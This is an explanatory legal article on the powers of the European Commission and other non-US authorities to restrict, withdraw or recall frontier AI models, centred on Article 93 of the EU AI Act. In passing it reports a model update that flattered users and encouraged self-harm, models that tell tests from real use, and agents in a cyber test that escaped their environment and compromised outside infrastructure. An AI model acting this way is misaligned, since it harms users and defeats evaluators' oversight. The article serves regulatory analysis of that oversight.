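# Enacted powers outside the United States to restrict, withdraw or recall frontier AI models

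## What it means to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model

An order to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model is a public authority's decision to limit or end its supply to the people and companies that use it. Regulators have long issued such orders for cars, toys and medicines, and several governments outside the United States can now issue them, or something close to them, for AI. The main authorities with these powers are the European Commission and the Chinese regulators led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Commission, the executive body of the European Union, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service. In the United States, comparable powers existed only in bills before Congress as of early October 2026.

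The terms "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" come from product safety law, and in places they fit AI badly. A faulty kettle is in one kitchen, but an AI model may run in a single company's data centres and be used in a hundred countries, or it may be stored as a file on the computers of thousands of people unknown to its developer. What an order can achieve depends largely on whether the model is hosted by one company or copies of it are held by many people.

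### Models, systems and the two ways of supplying them

A model is a very large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) together with the code that computes with them. The developer sets the numbers by training the model on data. Most people use a model through an AI system, which is a working product such as a chatbot. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, says that a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system only when something further, such as a user interface, is added. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o is one of the models that have run inside it. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, usually count as systems too because, according to the European Commission, they normally have some form of interface.

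The Act calls the company responsible for a model or system its "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or free. One model can be part of hundreds of systems from different companies. An order against one of those systems removes only that product, and everyone else can still use the underlying model. If the order is against the model itself, it can break every product that depends on it, including those of companies that did nothing wrong.

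The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and puts it in a stricter class, "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the Union market and spread at scale. "Frontier model" is an everyday term for one of the most capable models of its time, not a legal category, but frontier models fall into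 the stricter class almost by definition.

Many frontier developers keep the weights on servers that they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. People use a chat window, while companies' software uses an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for programs to exchange requests and answers. Customers receive text or images but never hold the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, the host can therefore monitor usage, cap the number of requests, cut off an account, change the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model.

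A developer can instead publish the file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download; the developer typically keeps the training data and training pipeline private. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own machines, train it further ("fine-tune" it) and pass it on without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some open-weight models are close to the frontier. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

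EU law treats both routes as supply. The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model or system for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and "placing on the market" as the first time this happens in the Union. The European Commission's examples include an API, a cloud service, a web chatbot, a public download site, a physical copy and a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. A model offered as a free download is therefore still on the market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

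### Four kinds of order, and what they are not

A restriction limits how a company may offer a model, to whom, or with which functions, but lets the company keep offering it. A regulator might confine a model to vetted business customers, or have the company switch off the model's ability to run code. Companies sometimes restrict their own models. The Chinese developer Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in 2026, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. An authority could order a company to follow the same sequence.

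Withdrawal stops further supply, so nobody new can obtain the model, but users keep whatever they already have. Recall requires the provider to take back, disable or put out of service what it has already supplied. Suspension of service is an order to stop offering an online service, for a time or until the company corrects some fault. It is the usual form in Chinese law, and it applies to the running service rather than the model as a product.

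In practice the categories overlap. A restriction that leaves no permitted users has the same effect as a withdrawal, and a suspension "until corrected" can easily outlast a model's commercial life.

A fine differs from these measures because the company pays and the model can stay online. A correction order requires the company to change something, such as writing missing documentation or strengthening a filter, but the company can usually keep selling the model in the meantime. A licence refusal comes before release and is possible only where the law requires permission to release a model. The AI Act does not require permission for general-purpose models, though a provider whose model passes the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks.

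A technical shutdown is the act of turning off the servers, deleting the files or replacing one version of a model with another. Companies do this without any authority ordering them to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found after release that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. An authority can also order a recall that no technical shutdown can carry out.

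### A gap in the wording of the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for AI models. Article 3(16) defines "recall of an AI system" as any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, or to take it out of service or disable its use. Article 3(17) defines "withdrawal of an AI system" as a measure to prevent a system already in the supply chain from being supplied on the market. Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

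Legislators could have closed the gap in 2026 but did not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, changed Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of a safety component and adding definitions of two classes of smaller company. Points 16 and 17 still have the same wording as in the European Commission's older copy of *Article 3*.

"Restrict" is the clearest of the three terms for models, because the Act defines "making available on the market" for both models and systems. The definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" mention only AI systems, so the most natural reading is to substitute "model" for "AI system". This works fairly well for withdrawal but less well for recall. The definition of recall covers systems made available to deployers, and the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system. Models go largely to other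 companies that build systems on them, so a recall that reached only deployers would miss many of a model's recipients. "Return to the provider" also means little for a file, since the holder can send it back and keep a copy. That leaves disabling the model or taking it out of service.

The most important word in both definitions may be "aiming", because it makes them depend on a measure's purpose and not on its success. A provider that did everything it could to have the copies of its model disabled could therefore claim to have carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies survived. The Commission could answer that a request for recall requires the provider to achieve the result, and Article 93 does not settle which reading is correct.

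It is also unclear what counts as "the model". The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the large first training run as the same model, so a provider could hardly escape an order by releasing an update under a new name. Somebody else who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few modifications come near it. People whose changes are not significant are not providers of a model, so Article 93 does not apply to them, yet the original provider has no control over their altered copies.

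All of this is inference. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out.

### Four test cases

The four cases in the table show how much the result of an order depends on the way a developer uses or supplies its model. The table covers only the physical effect of an order, not whether any authority has the legal power to make one.

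| Case | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall | Suspension of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hosted model with users in many countries | Effective: the host can filter by country, customer or function | Effective: the host closes access | Almost the same act as withdrawal | Effective, and easy to reverse |
| B. Weights already downloaded thousands of times | Affects later official downloads only | Removes the official files; other copies circulate | No physical means of completing it | Stops the developer's own service; copies run on |
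| C. Unreleased model used only inside its developer | No offer to limit | No supply to stop | Easy, if the word covers internal use | No public service to suspend |
| D. Released model that meets every legal duty but proves dangerous | As in A or B | As in A or B | As in A or B | As in A or B |

In **Case A**, the host controls the running copies and can act on all of them at once, as OpenAI did voluntarily when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same here, because users of a hosted model have no copy of it, and closing access ends both supply and use. The two differ for a product like a kettle, because some kettles are still in the warehouse and others are already in people's kitchens. The exception is a customer that has a copy of the model on its own infrastructure. The provider would have to get that copy deleted or disabled, either by contract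 or through a technical control.

Even a perfect recall leaves behind what the model has already produced, including any code that customers have put into their own products. It also harms third parties, because software that depends on the API stops working when the API does. A restriction will therefore often be more sensible for a hosted model. The host can push a fix to every user at once, and it can usually tell roughly which country a customer is in from network addresses and billing details. Whether one country's order can oblige the host to cut off users elsewhere is a legal question of territorial reach.

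In **Case B**, the legal term describes something that cannot physically be done in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model after its public release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, reaches the same conclusion. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. That last judgement is somewhat more credible because Z.AI itself releases model weights. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, at more than three million a month.

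In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 with open weights and took it down a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had downloaded the model in those hours and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face. The model stayed available even though the developer withdrew it willingly, on the same day, and without a regulator having to prove anything first. An authority that needed weeks to reach a decision would be in a much worse position.

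An order could still limit access to an open model after its weights are released. The sites that distribute weights, and the companies that run open models for paying customers, can remove a model or check who is requesting it. Tse and colleagues count such platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining means of control. Running or retraining the largest open models also takes substantial computing power and skill, so many people who could download one will in practice use it through someone else's servers. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even though no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing copies already downloaded.

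An order to hosting companies to remove a model mostly cuts off ordinary users. According to Tse and colleagues, the danger of misuse at the frontier lies chiefly with well-resourced actors, who can afford the hardware, and such an order would have little effect on a group that already has the weights on its own machines. People also upload altered copies under other names, and these copies do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights, and researchers can often infer which base model a variant came from. Both methods help platforms find copies, but someone who makes an effort can defeat them. A corrected version from the developer is no substitute for withdrawal, because each user decides whether to install it.

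Research on encrypting model weights might change this. If the developer encrypted the weights and the processor held the key, the model would run only after an authorised decryption, and the provider could revoke the authorisation. Tse and colleagues describe the idea as promising but undemonstrated at the scale of frontier models. A model released this way would also be much less open than the models now called open.

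**Case C.** Unlike in case B, the developer has every copy and could quickly switch the model off. But three of the four orders apply only to a model offered to the public, and this one has not been. Recall might fit, in its sense of disabling use, but only if the developer counts as its own deployer.

Whether the AI Act applies to an unreleased model depends on how the developer uses it. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the Union. Recital 97 of the Act exempts purely internal processes outside those two situations, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's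 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, also denied the exemption to models with systemic risk. The Act therefore plausibly covers a company that writes its commercial software with an unreleased frontier model, and plausibly excludes one that is only testing such a model. The boundary is not sharp, and a recital guides how a law is interpreted but does not itself create duties.

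**Case D.** The physical effects depend on how the developer released the model, as in A or B. The legal question differs, because a power that requires a breach of duty cannot be used against a company that has committed none. This case is plausible. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can carry out every required evaluation in good faith and still miss a dangerous behaviour. They also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a model that was safe on release may become less safe when a customer fine-tunes it.

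If a dangerous model is hosted and an older version was safe, the mildest remedy is to restore the older version. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as a model, so both versions would normally be the same model, and restoring the older one would look more like a mitigation or a restriction than a withdrawal. Article 93 lists mitigation measures separately and attaches a specific condition to them.

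### Who holds the powers

Product regulators treat AI as goods on a market. In the EU, these are the national market surveillance authorities, which supervise many AI systems, and the Commission, which has sole power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers and acts through its AI Office. Internet regulators such as China's CAC treat a chatbot as an online service that puts content before the public. Data protection authorities supervise the use of personal data, and banning the processing of that data can stop a service that needs it to run. Ministries may act under wider powers over communications, trade or security. A single chatbot can fall under several of these authorities at once, and each must show something different before it may act.

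An enacted law can require a company to stop offering a model and penalize it if it does not. Advisories and bills do not give a government that power. An advisory states what a government wants. Companies may well comply, particularly if the ministry that issued it also decides on other things they need, but their compliance does not show that the ministry could have forced them. In 2024, India's government demanded that companies seek permission before releasing certain models, then dropped the demand. Anyone who counted the first announcement as law would have recorded a licensing regime that did not last. A bill imposes no obligations, and its triggers and deadlines can change up to the final vote.

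## The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

A single line of the EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c), gives the European Commission the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found no other binding stop provision aimed at the general-purpose model itself; the rest concern systems and services. The Commission's power comes late in a procedure that usually begins with requests for documents and can end in a fine. A case does not have to go through every step, but each step has its own condition.

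### The steps of a case

A case can start in several ways. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate, under *Article 88* (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The AI Office can also start a case on its own initiative, or after a complaint from a downstream provider, a company that has built someone else's model into its own product. *Recital 162*, in the European Commission's text, treats these all as routes to investigating "possible infringements", a phrase that matters when lawyers interpret what Article 93 requires.

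A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission has recruited to advise on the Act, can also prompt an investigation. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's point of contact. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". An alert therefore justifies investigating a model but not withdrawing it, and the Commission can act without one.

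Most cases will begin with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and any further information needed to assess compliance. The panel can prompt a request if it needs the information for its own tasks and the request is proportionate. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. These documents matter because the Commission has few other ways to get information from inside a model company. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that, unlike the EU's laws on digital platforms, the Act gives the Commission no direct power over model providers to interview staff or inspect premises.

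The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board. *Article 92* allows this on two grounds. The first is to assess the provider's compliance, but only if the information already gathered is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. This second ground applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, but it doesn't require an earlier information request or any suspicion that the provider has broken a rule.

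To evaluate a model, the Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), extend this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. Finding people to do the testing may be harder than getting access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even more limited.

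Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During a dialogue over measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission may then make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising remedies without a formal finding against it. This route covers only the mitigation of systemic risk, so a provider cannot use it to settle a failure to publish a summary of its training data.

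If the dialogue fails, or if the AI Office never opens one, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. If the provider does not carry them out, the Commission can fine it under Article 101.

### What the Commission must show before a withdrawal

The condition "where necessary and appropriate" in Article 93(1) applies to all three measures it lists. Two of them also have their own conditions.

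Under point (a), the Commission may request that providers of general-purpose models take appropriate measures to comply with their ordinary duties under Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 covers technical documentation, information for downstream companies, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission would naturally make such a request when a provider breaches one of these duties.

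Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. As *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) summarises them, providers must evaluate such models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. A company that protected a frontier model's weights poorly would breach Article 55, and the Commission could fine it. But as point (a) is worded, the Commission could not use it to get the security fixed and would have to use point (b) or (c).

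Point (b) allows the Commission to request mitigation measures only after an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". The phrase presumably means more than the panel's "reason to suspect", because the concern must rest on what the evaluators found, but less than proof that harm will occur. Under the Act's definition of "systemic risk", given in full in Springlex's annotated copy of the article, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a significant impact on the Union market can result from either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

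Point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, does not mention a breach, an evaluation or a risk, so lawyers can read it in two ways.

On one reading, the condition in point (b) does not apply to point (c), so the Commission need only show that the measure is necessary and appropriate. The main argument for this reading is that the legislature attached a detailed condition to point (b) and none to point (c), which immediately follows it, and a court would normally treat that difference as deliberate. *Recital 164* also offers some support. It lists "risk mitigation measures in the case of identified systemic risks as well as" restriction, withdrawal and recall, which links identified risks to mitigation and treats the market measures separately.

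Practical considerations also support this reading, because an evaluation depends on access that the provider controls. If a withdrawal always required a finished evaluation, an uncooperative company could keep a dangerous model on the market by withholding that access, and would risk only a fine. The gap over Article 55 supports this reading too. If point (c) were available only after (a) or (b), the Commission could not order a model off the market for a grave security failure until it had run an evaluation.

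On the other reading, point (c) is the most severe response to the problems described in points (a) and (b), and the Commission must first establish one of those problems. The recitals support this reading well. Recital 164 presents all the measures, including withdrawal, as ways to make "compliance with the obligations" enforceable, and Recital 162 is about infringements. Article 88 likewise gives the Commission its powers to supervise and enforce a chapter of duties.

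The structure of the list is perhaps a better argument. It would be odd if the Commission needed a completed evaluation to ask for a stronger filter but not to ask for the removal of the whole model. It could then avoid the test in (b) by asking for the more severe measure. The Commission's implementing regulation also slightly supports this reading, because it allows an urgent order keeping a model off the market only on a prima facie finding of infringement. But that power belongs to the procedure for fines, which mostly concerns infringements anyway.

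Published commentary does not settle the matter. Christoph writes that the AI Office can require any measure in Article 93, including withdrawal, when it "identifies noncompliance or serious systemic risk". A legal briefing on Mondaq describes restricting a model's availability as a step that follows an evaluation and is reserved for "serious cases". Perez describes the power without mentioning any condition for its use. All three summarise the Act without arguing for an interpretation, so they are weak evidence of how a court would decide.

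The first reading fits the text better, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it. The structural objection has merit, but the EU principle of proportionality answers much of it. Under that principle, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no milder measure may be able to achieve the same result, and the burden must not be excessive. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" restates much of this test. To justify a withdrawal, the Commission would have to explain why mitigation or a restriction would not be enough, and the evidence for that would usually come from an evaluation. A careful Commission would therefore probably prepare its case as if the second reading were correct.

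The choice of reading still matters in some situations. The Commission might have strong evidence from elsewhere, such as an incident report or another government's tests, but no evaluation of its own. Or the model might fall outside the systemic-risk class and its provider might have completed all the required paperwork. In either situation, the Commission could request a withdrawal under the first reading if it could show that the measure was proportionate, but it could not under the second.

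A court could also adopt a compromise and hold that point (c) requires either a serious systemic risk or a breach of any duty in the chapter, including those in Article 55. This reading would fit the recitals' emphasis on compliance and close the gap left by point (a), but the wording of Article 93 supports it less than it supports either of the main readings.

### Requests, refusals and fines

The Commission's power to "request" measures under Article 93 is binding. The Act also uses "request" for documents and for access to a model, and in those cases it adds that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission has asked for. Article 93 has no such sentence, but under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider solely for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Perez accordingly writes that the Commission can "require" a provider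 to withdraw a model.

The Act does not explain why it uses the verb "request". The word suits a procedure in which the Commission is supposed to talk first, accept commitments if they are good enough, and punish only at the end. It also fits the fact that the provider, not the Commission, runs the servers. When the operator of a non-compliant AI system fails to act, the national authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the product, but Article 93 has no such second stage for models. A request does not make it illegal for customers to keep using a model, nor does it oblige a cloud company or download site to remove one. If the provider refuses, the only remedy these articles give the Commission is a fine.

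Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a provider with €20 billion of turnover is therefore €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million of turnover. For a start-up with €100 million of turnover, that maximum is 15% of turnover. The Commission can fine a provider of any size less than €15 million.

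The same ceiling applies to all four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, mishandling an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a requested measure. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for failures over information and access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. The Mondaq briefing puts the ceiling for ignoring an information request at 3%, as Article 101 does, and links the lower figures to a different article, on AI systems.

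When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, any binding commitments, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Before imposing the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response, which the provider has at least 21 days to submit under the implementing regulation. The Commission can request a measure without first opening this procedure, then open it later if the provider refuses. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine and, according to *Recital 169*, can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. Article 94 and EU market surveillance law give the provider further procedural rights.

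The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A company that flatly refuses to comply acts intentionally, but one that tried and failed to carry out an impossible measure has a defence.

A rich provider might choose to pay the fine and keep its model online. The company with €20 billion of turnover would face a maximum fine of €600 million, while its European revenue would be €5 billion a year if it earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU. Much depends on whether the Commission could fine the company again. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which usually means a charge for each day of delay, when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but its operative sentence authorises only fines. The Commission could probably make a new request and treat a new refusal as a separate failure, though the Act does not settle this either.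 Few large companies would want to test the point, because customers in the EU would be building products on a model that the Commission had asked the company to remove.

### Which models the power covers

Articles 91 to 93 apply to general-purpose models, though some parts apply only to those in the systemic-risk class. A model can enter that class by passing the training-compute threshold, or the Commission can designate it under Article 51(1)(b) if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model passes the threshold may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the Union market, including one established elsewhere.

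A specialised model might not count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines test for the ability to generate language, images or video. The status of ESM3, a model for protein biology, is unclear under this test. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission interpret "generality" and "distinct tasks" more broadly, so that ESM3 counts as general-purpose, and then designate it as posing a systemic risk. Because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission could instead rewrite them without any other institution's consent. Until it does either, the developer of a dangerous biology model could argue that Article 93 does not apply to the model.

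**Open weights.** Article 93 still applies to a model whose weights have been published. The Act relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the parameters and certain other information. Developers of these models need not draw up the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, nor appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The Commission therefore has fewer possible breaches to rely on under point (a) for a smaller open model. None of the relaxations applies to models with systemic risk, so the Commission has the same power over an open frontier model as over a closed one.

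The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the legal publisher Chambers notes. GPT-4o was in use well before August 2025, so the later deadline applies to it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model has no grace period. An updated version of an older model may well keep the extra time, because the Commission's guidelines would normally treat it as the same model.

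The grace period clearly blocks a request under point (a) for now, since a provider cannot breach a duty it does not yet have to comply with. Its effect on the rest of Article 93 is less clear. The transitional rule postpones the provider's obligations and does not mention the Commission's powers. On that basis, the AI Office could evaluate an older systemic-risk model today, and the Commission could ask for mitigation or a withdrawal. A provider would answer that these powers exist to enforce duties that do not bind it until 2027. This disagreement, another form of the dispute over point (c), will matter less each year as newer models replace the ones that qualify for the delay.

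**Internal use.** Whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses depends on what counts as placing it on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out two arguments for coverage. The first, based on Recital 97, is that when a developer builds its model into an AI system for its own staff, the law should treat the model as placed on the market along with the system. The second is a broad reading of "placing on the market" as making a model available for use in any business context in the Union, including the developer's own.

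The same paper notes, against both arguments, that the obligations apply "once" a model is on the market and that the Act exempts research and prototyping. The second argument also strains the ordinary meaning of the Act's definition, which refers to supply, since supply normally involves someone other than the supplier. The first argument is more plausible, but it rests on a recital. The Commission's guidelines cover internal use that serves outside customers or affects people's rights, but not pure testing.

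### The power applied to the four cases

Case A is a hosted model with users in many countries. The Commission can ask the provider to withdraw it from the EU, and the provider can comply within hours. The Commission's difficulty would be showing that withdrawal is proportionate. The provider could instead restore an earlier version, switch off one function or limit access to vetted customers, and the Commission would have to explain why none of these was enough. It would also have to consider the companies whose products depend on the model.

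The wording of a restriction also affects how easily a provider can comply. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A restriction by country would have been much easier to carry out, and a Commission request limited to the Union market would be a restriction of that kind.

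In Case B, thousands of people have already downloaded the weights. The Commission can ask the developer to remove the official files, stop its own hosted service and recall the model. But Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures, so a developer that took down its files, told known recipients to delete their copies and asked download sites to remove the rest would be hard to fine for the copies that survived. The uncertainty over whether a recall must succeed or only be attempted therefore matters less. The Commission might instead fine the developer for breaching Article 55 by releasing the weights without adequate safeguards, but that would not remove the copies already downloaded.

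Article 93 gives the Commission no direct power over the download sites, because a site that only stores someone else's model is not the model's provider. The Commission would have to make a separate request to a company that has modified the model heavily enough to become a provider itself.

The argument that the Commission can use its power is weakest in Case C, where a developer uses an unreleased model only internally. Article 93 does not apply to a pure research model, even if the model harms outsiders. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cyber test escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. If an unreleased model did the same, its developer could argue that the research exemption still covered it. If the developer's internal use does count as placing the model on the market, point (b) fits best, because a request for mitigation could cover internal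 access, containment and monitoring.

Case D is a released model that meets every legal duty but proves dangerous. The Commission can act if the model is in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office may evaluate the model for systemic risk without suspecting a breach, and if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, point (b) allows the Commission to request mitigation. If mitigation would not be enough, the Commission could then request a withdrawal under either reading of point (c). The second reading would prevent this only if a court extended it to require an infringement for every measure in Article 93, which would be hard to reconcile with the wording of point (b).

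A provider that learned of a serious systemic risk and did nothing would usually soon be in breach of Article 55, which requires it to mitigate such risks. According to Perez, companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also undertake, under Measure 4.2, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company makes that judgement itself, so one that underestimates the danger will see no reason to act.

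Case D is harder when the general-purpose model is compliant and falls below the systemic-risk class. The Commission cannot use point (a), because the provider has broken no rule, or point (b), because systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities. It would have to either rely on point (c) alone and defend the first reading in court, or designate the model as a systemic risk and evaluate it before requesting anything.

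## Urgent orders in the EU before a case is complete

Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets procedural rules for general-purpose models, gives the Commission a quicker way to stop a model than a request under Article 93. The Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens formal proceedings. These are urgent orders based on a first view of the evidence, and the only example in Article 5(3) is keeping a model off the market. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It is doubtful whether the AI Act allowed the Commission to create this power, and so it is also doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for ignoring an order.

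### What the Commission must show

The power covers providers of all general-purpose models, including those below the systemic-risk class. The Commission acts "by decision", an EU act that binds the company it names, whereas Article 93 provides for requests. Blocking a model is only one example of what the Commission can order, so it could choose a milder measure, such as making the provider switch off one function. An order to keep a model off the market would not, by itself, apply to copies that customers already hold.

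The European Commission's regulation does not define urgency. The natural test is whether the damage would probably happen before the Commission could finish its ordinary procedure. That procedure can be fairly short, since a provider facing an Article 93 request normally gets a hearing period of at least ten working days. If the damage would probably not happen for two or three weeks, the Commission would struggle to call the case urgent.

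**Risk of serious damage.** The phrase "serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds relating to the public interest" is clumsy, because grounds can't be damaged. It seems to combine two older provisions, one on interim measures in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and one on urgent decisions in the EU's rules on product inspections. A sensible reading is serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, such as fundamental rights.

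Article 5(3) sets a lower threshold than EU competition law, which requires damage that is both serious and irreparable. The risk need not be systemic, and the Commission need not have evaluated the model first. An incident report or another government's test results could be enough evidence.

The evidence must show a **prima facie infringement**, meaning that on first examination it points to a breach of the AI Act. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court faulted the Commission for requiring a clear and flagrant infringement before it would consider interim measures. A court would probably apply the same less demanding standard under the AI Act. Any breach of the Act counts, including a breach of Article 55, which point (a) of Article 93 does not mention.

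Article 5(3) does not require the breach to have caused the danger. Read literally, it would let the Commission block a model because a summary of its training data was missing and the model posed an unrelated biosecurity risk. A court would very likely require a connection between the breach and the danger, because taking a model off the market is a disproportionate response to missing paperwork.

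This third element may put Case D, the compliant but dangerous model, outside the power. Suppose a provider has carried out every required evaluation, and the model then gives real help with attacks on hospital networks. The case is urgent and the possible damage is serious, but there is no infringement. The Commission could reply that a provider that knows of the danger and does nothing will soon breach Article 55. That argument is weakest in the first hours, when an urgent order would do the most good, and grows stronger the longer the provider does nothing.

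The Commission cannot make the argument for some models. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and providers of older models still in their grace period can hardly infringe, even prima facie, duties that do not yet bind them.

The Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings", but no provision covers an emergency discovered afterwards. On a literal reading, the Commission would lose this power by opening its case promptly, and would have to use Article 93 instead. The text also sets no maximum duration for interim measures. A court would presumably expect an expiry date or regular review, since a measure with no end would not be interim in any ordinary sense.

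### Did the AI Act give the Commission this power?

EU institutions have only the powers that the treaties and EU legislation give them. Parliament and the Council often leave the details of a law to the Commission, which then adopts an implementing act. The Court of Justice set out the limits on these acts in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a dispute about a job-search network. An implementing act must follow the law's essential aims and be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. It may not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points.

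The Commission based its regulation on two provisions of the AI Act. One is Article 92(6), under which it adopts "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations" of models. This provision gives little support for a power to block a model, because testing a model does not involve blocking it and can be done while it is on sale.

The other is Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An interim order is not a safeguard, since safeguards protect the provider. It does not seem to be a "detailed arrangement" either, because the Commission makes it before the proceedings begin. The order also does not help the Commission decide on a fine, or collect one, since a company can pay while its model stays online.

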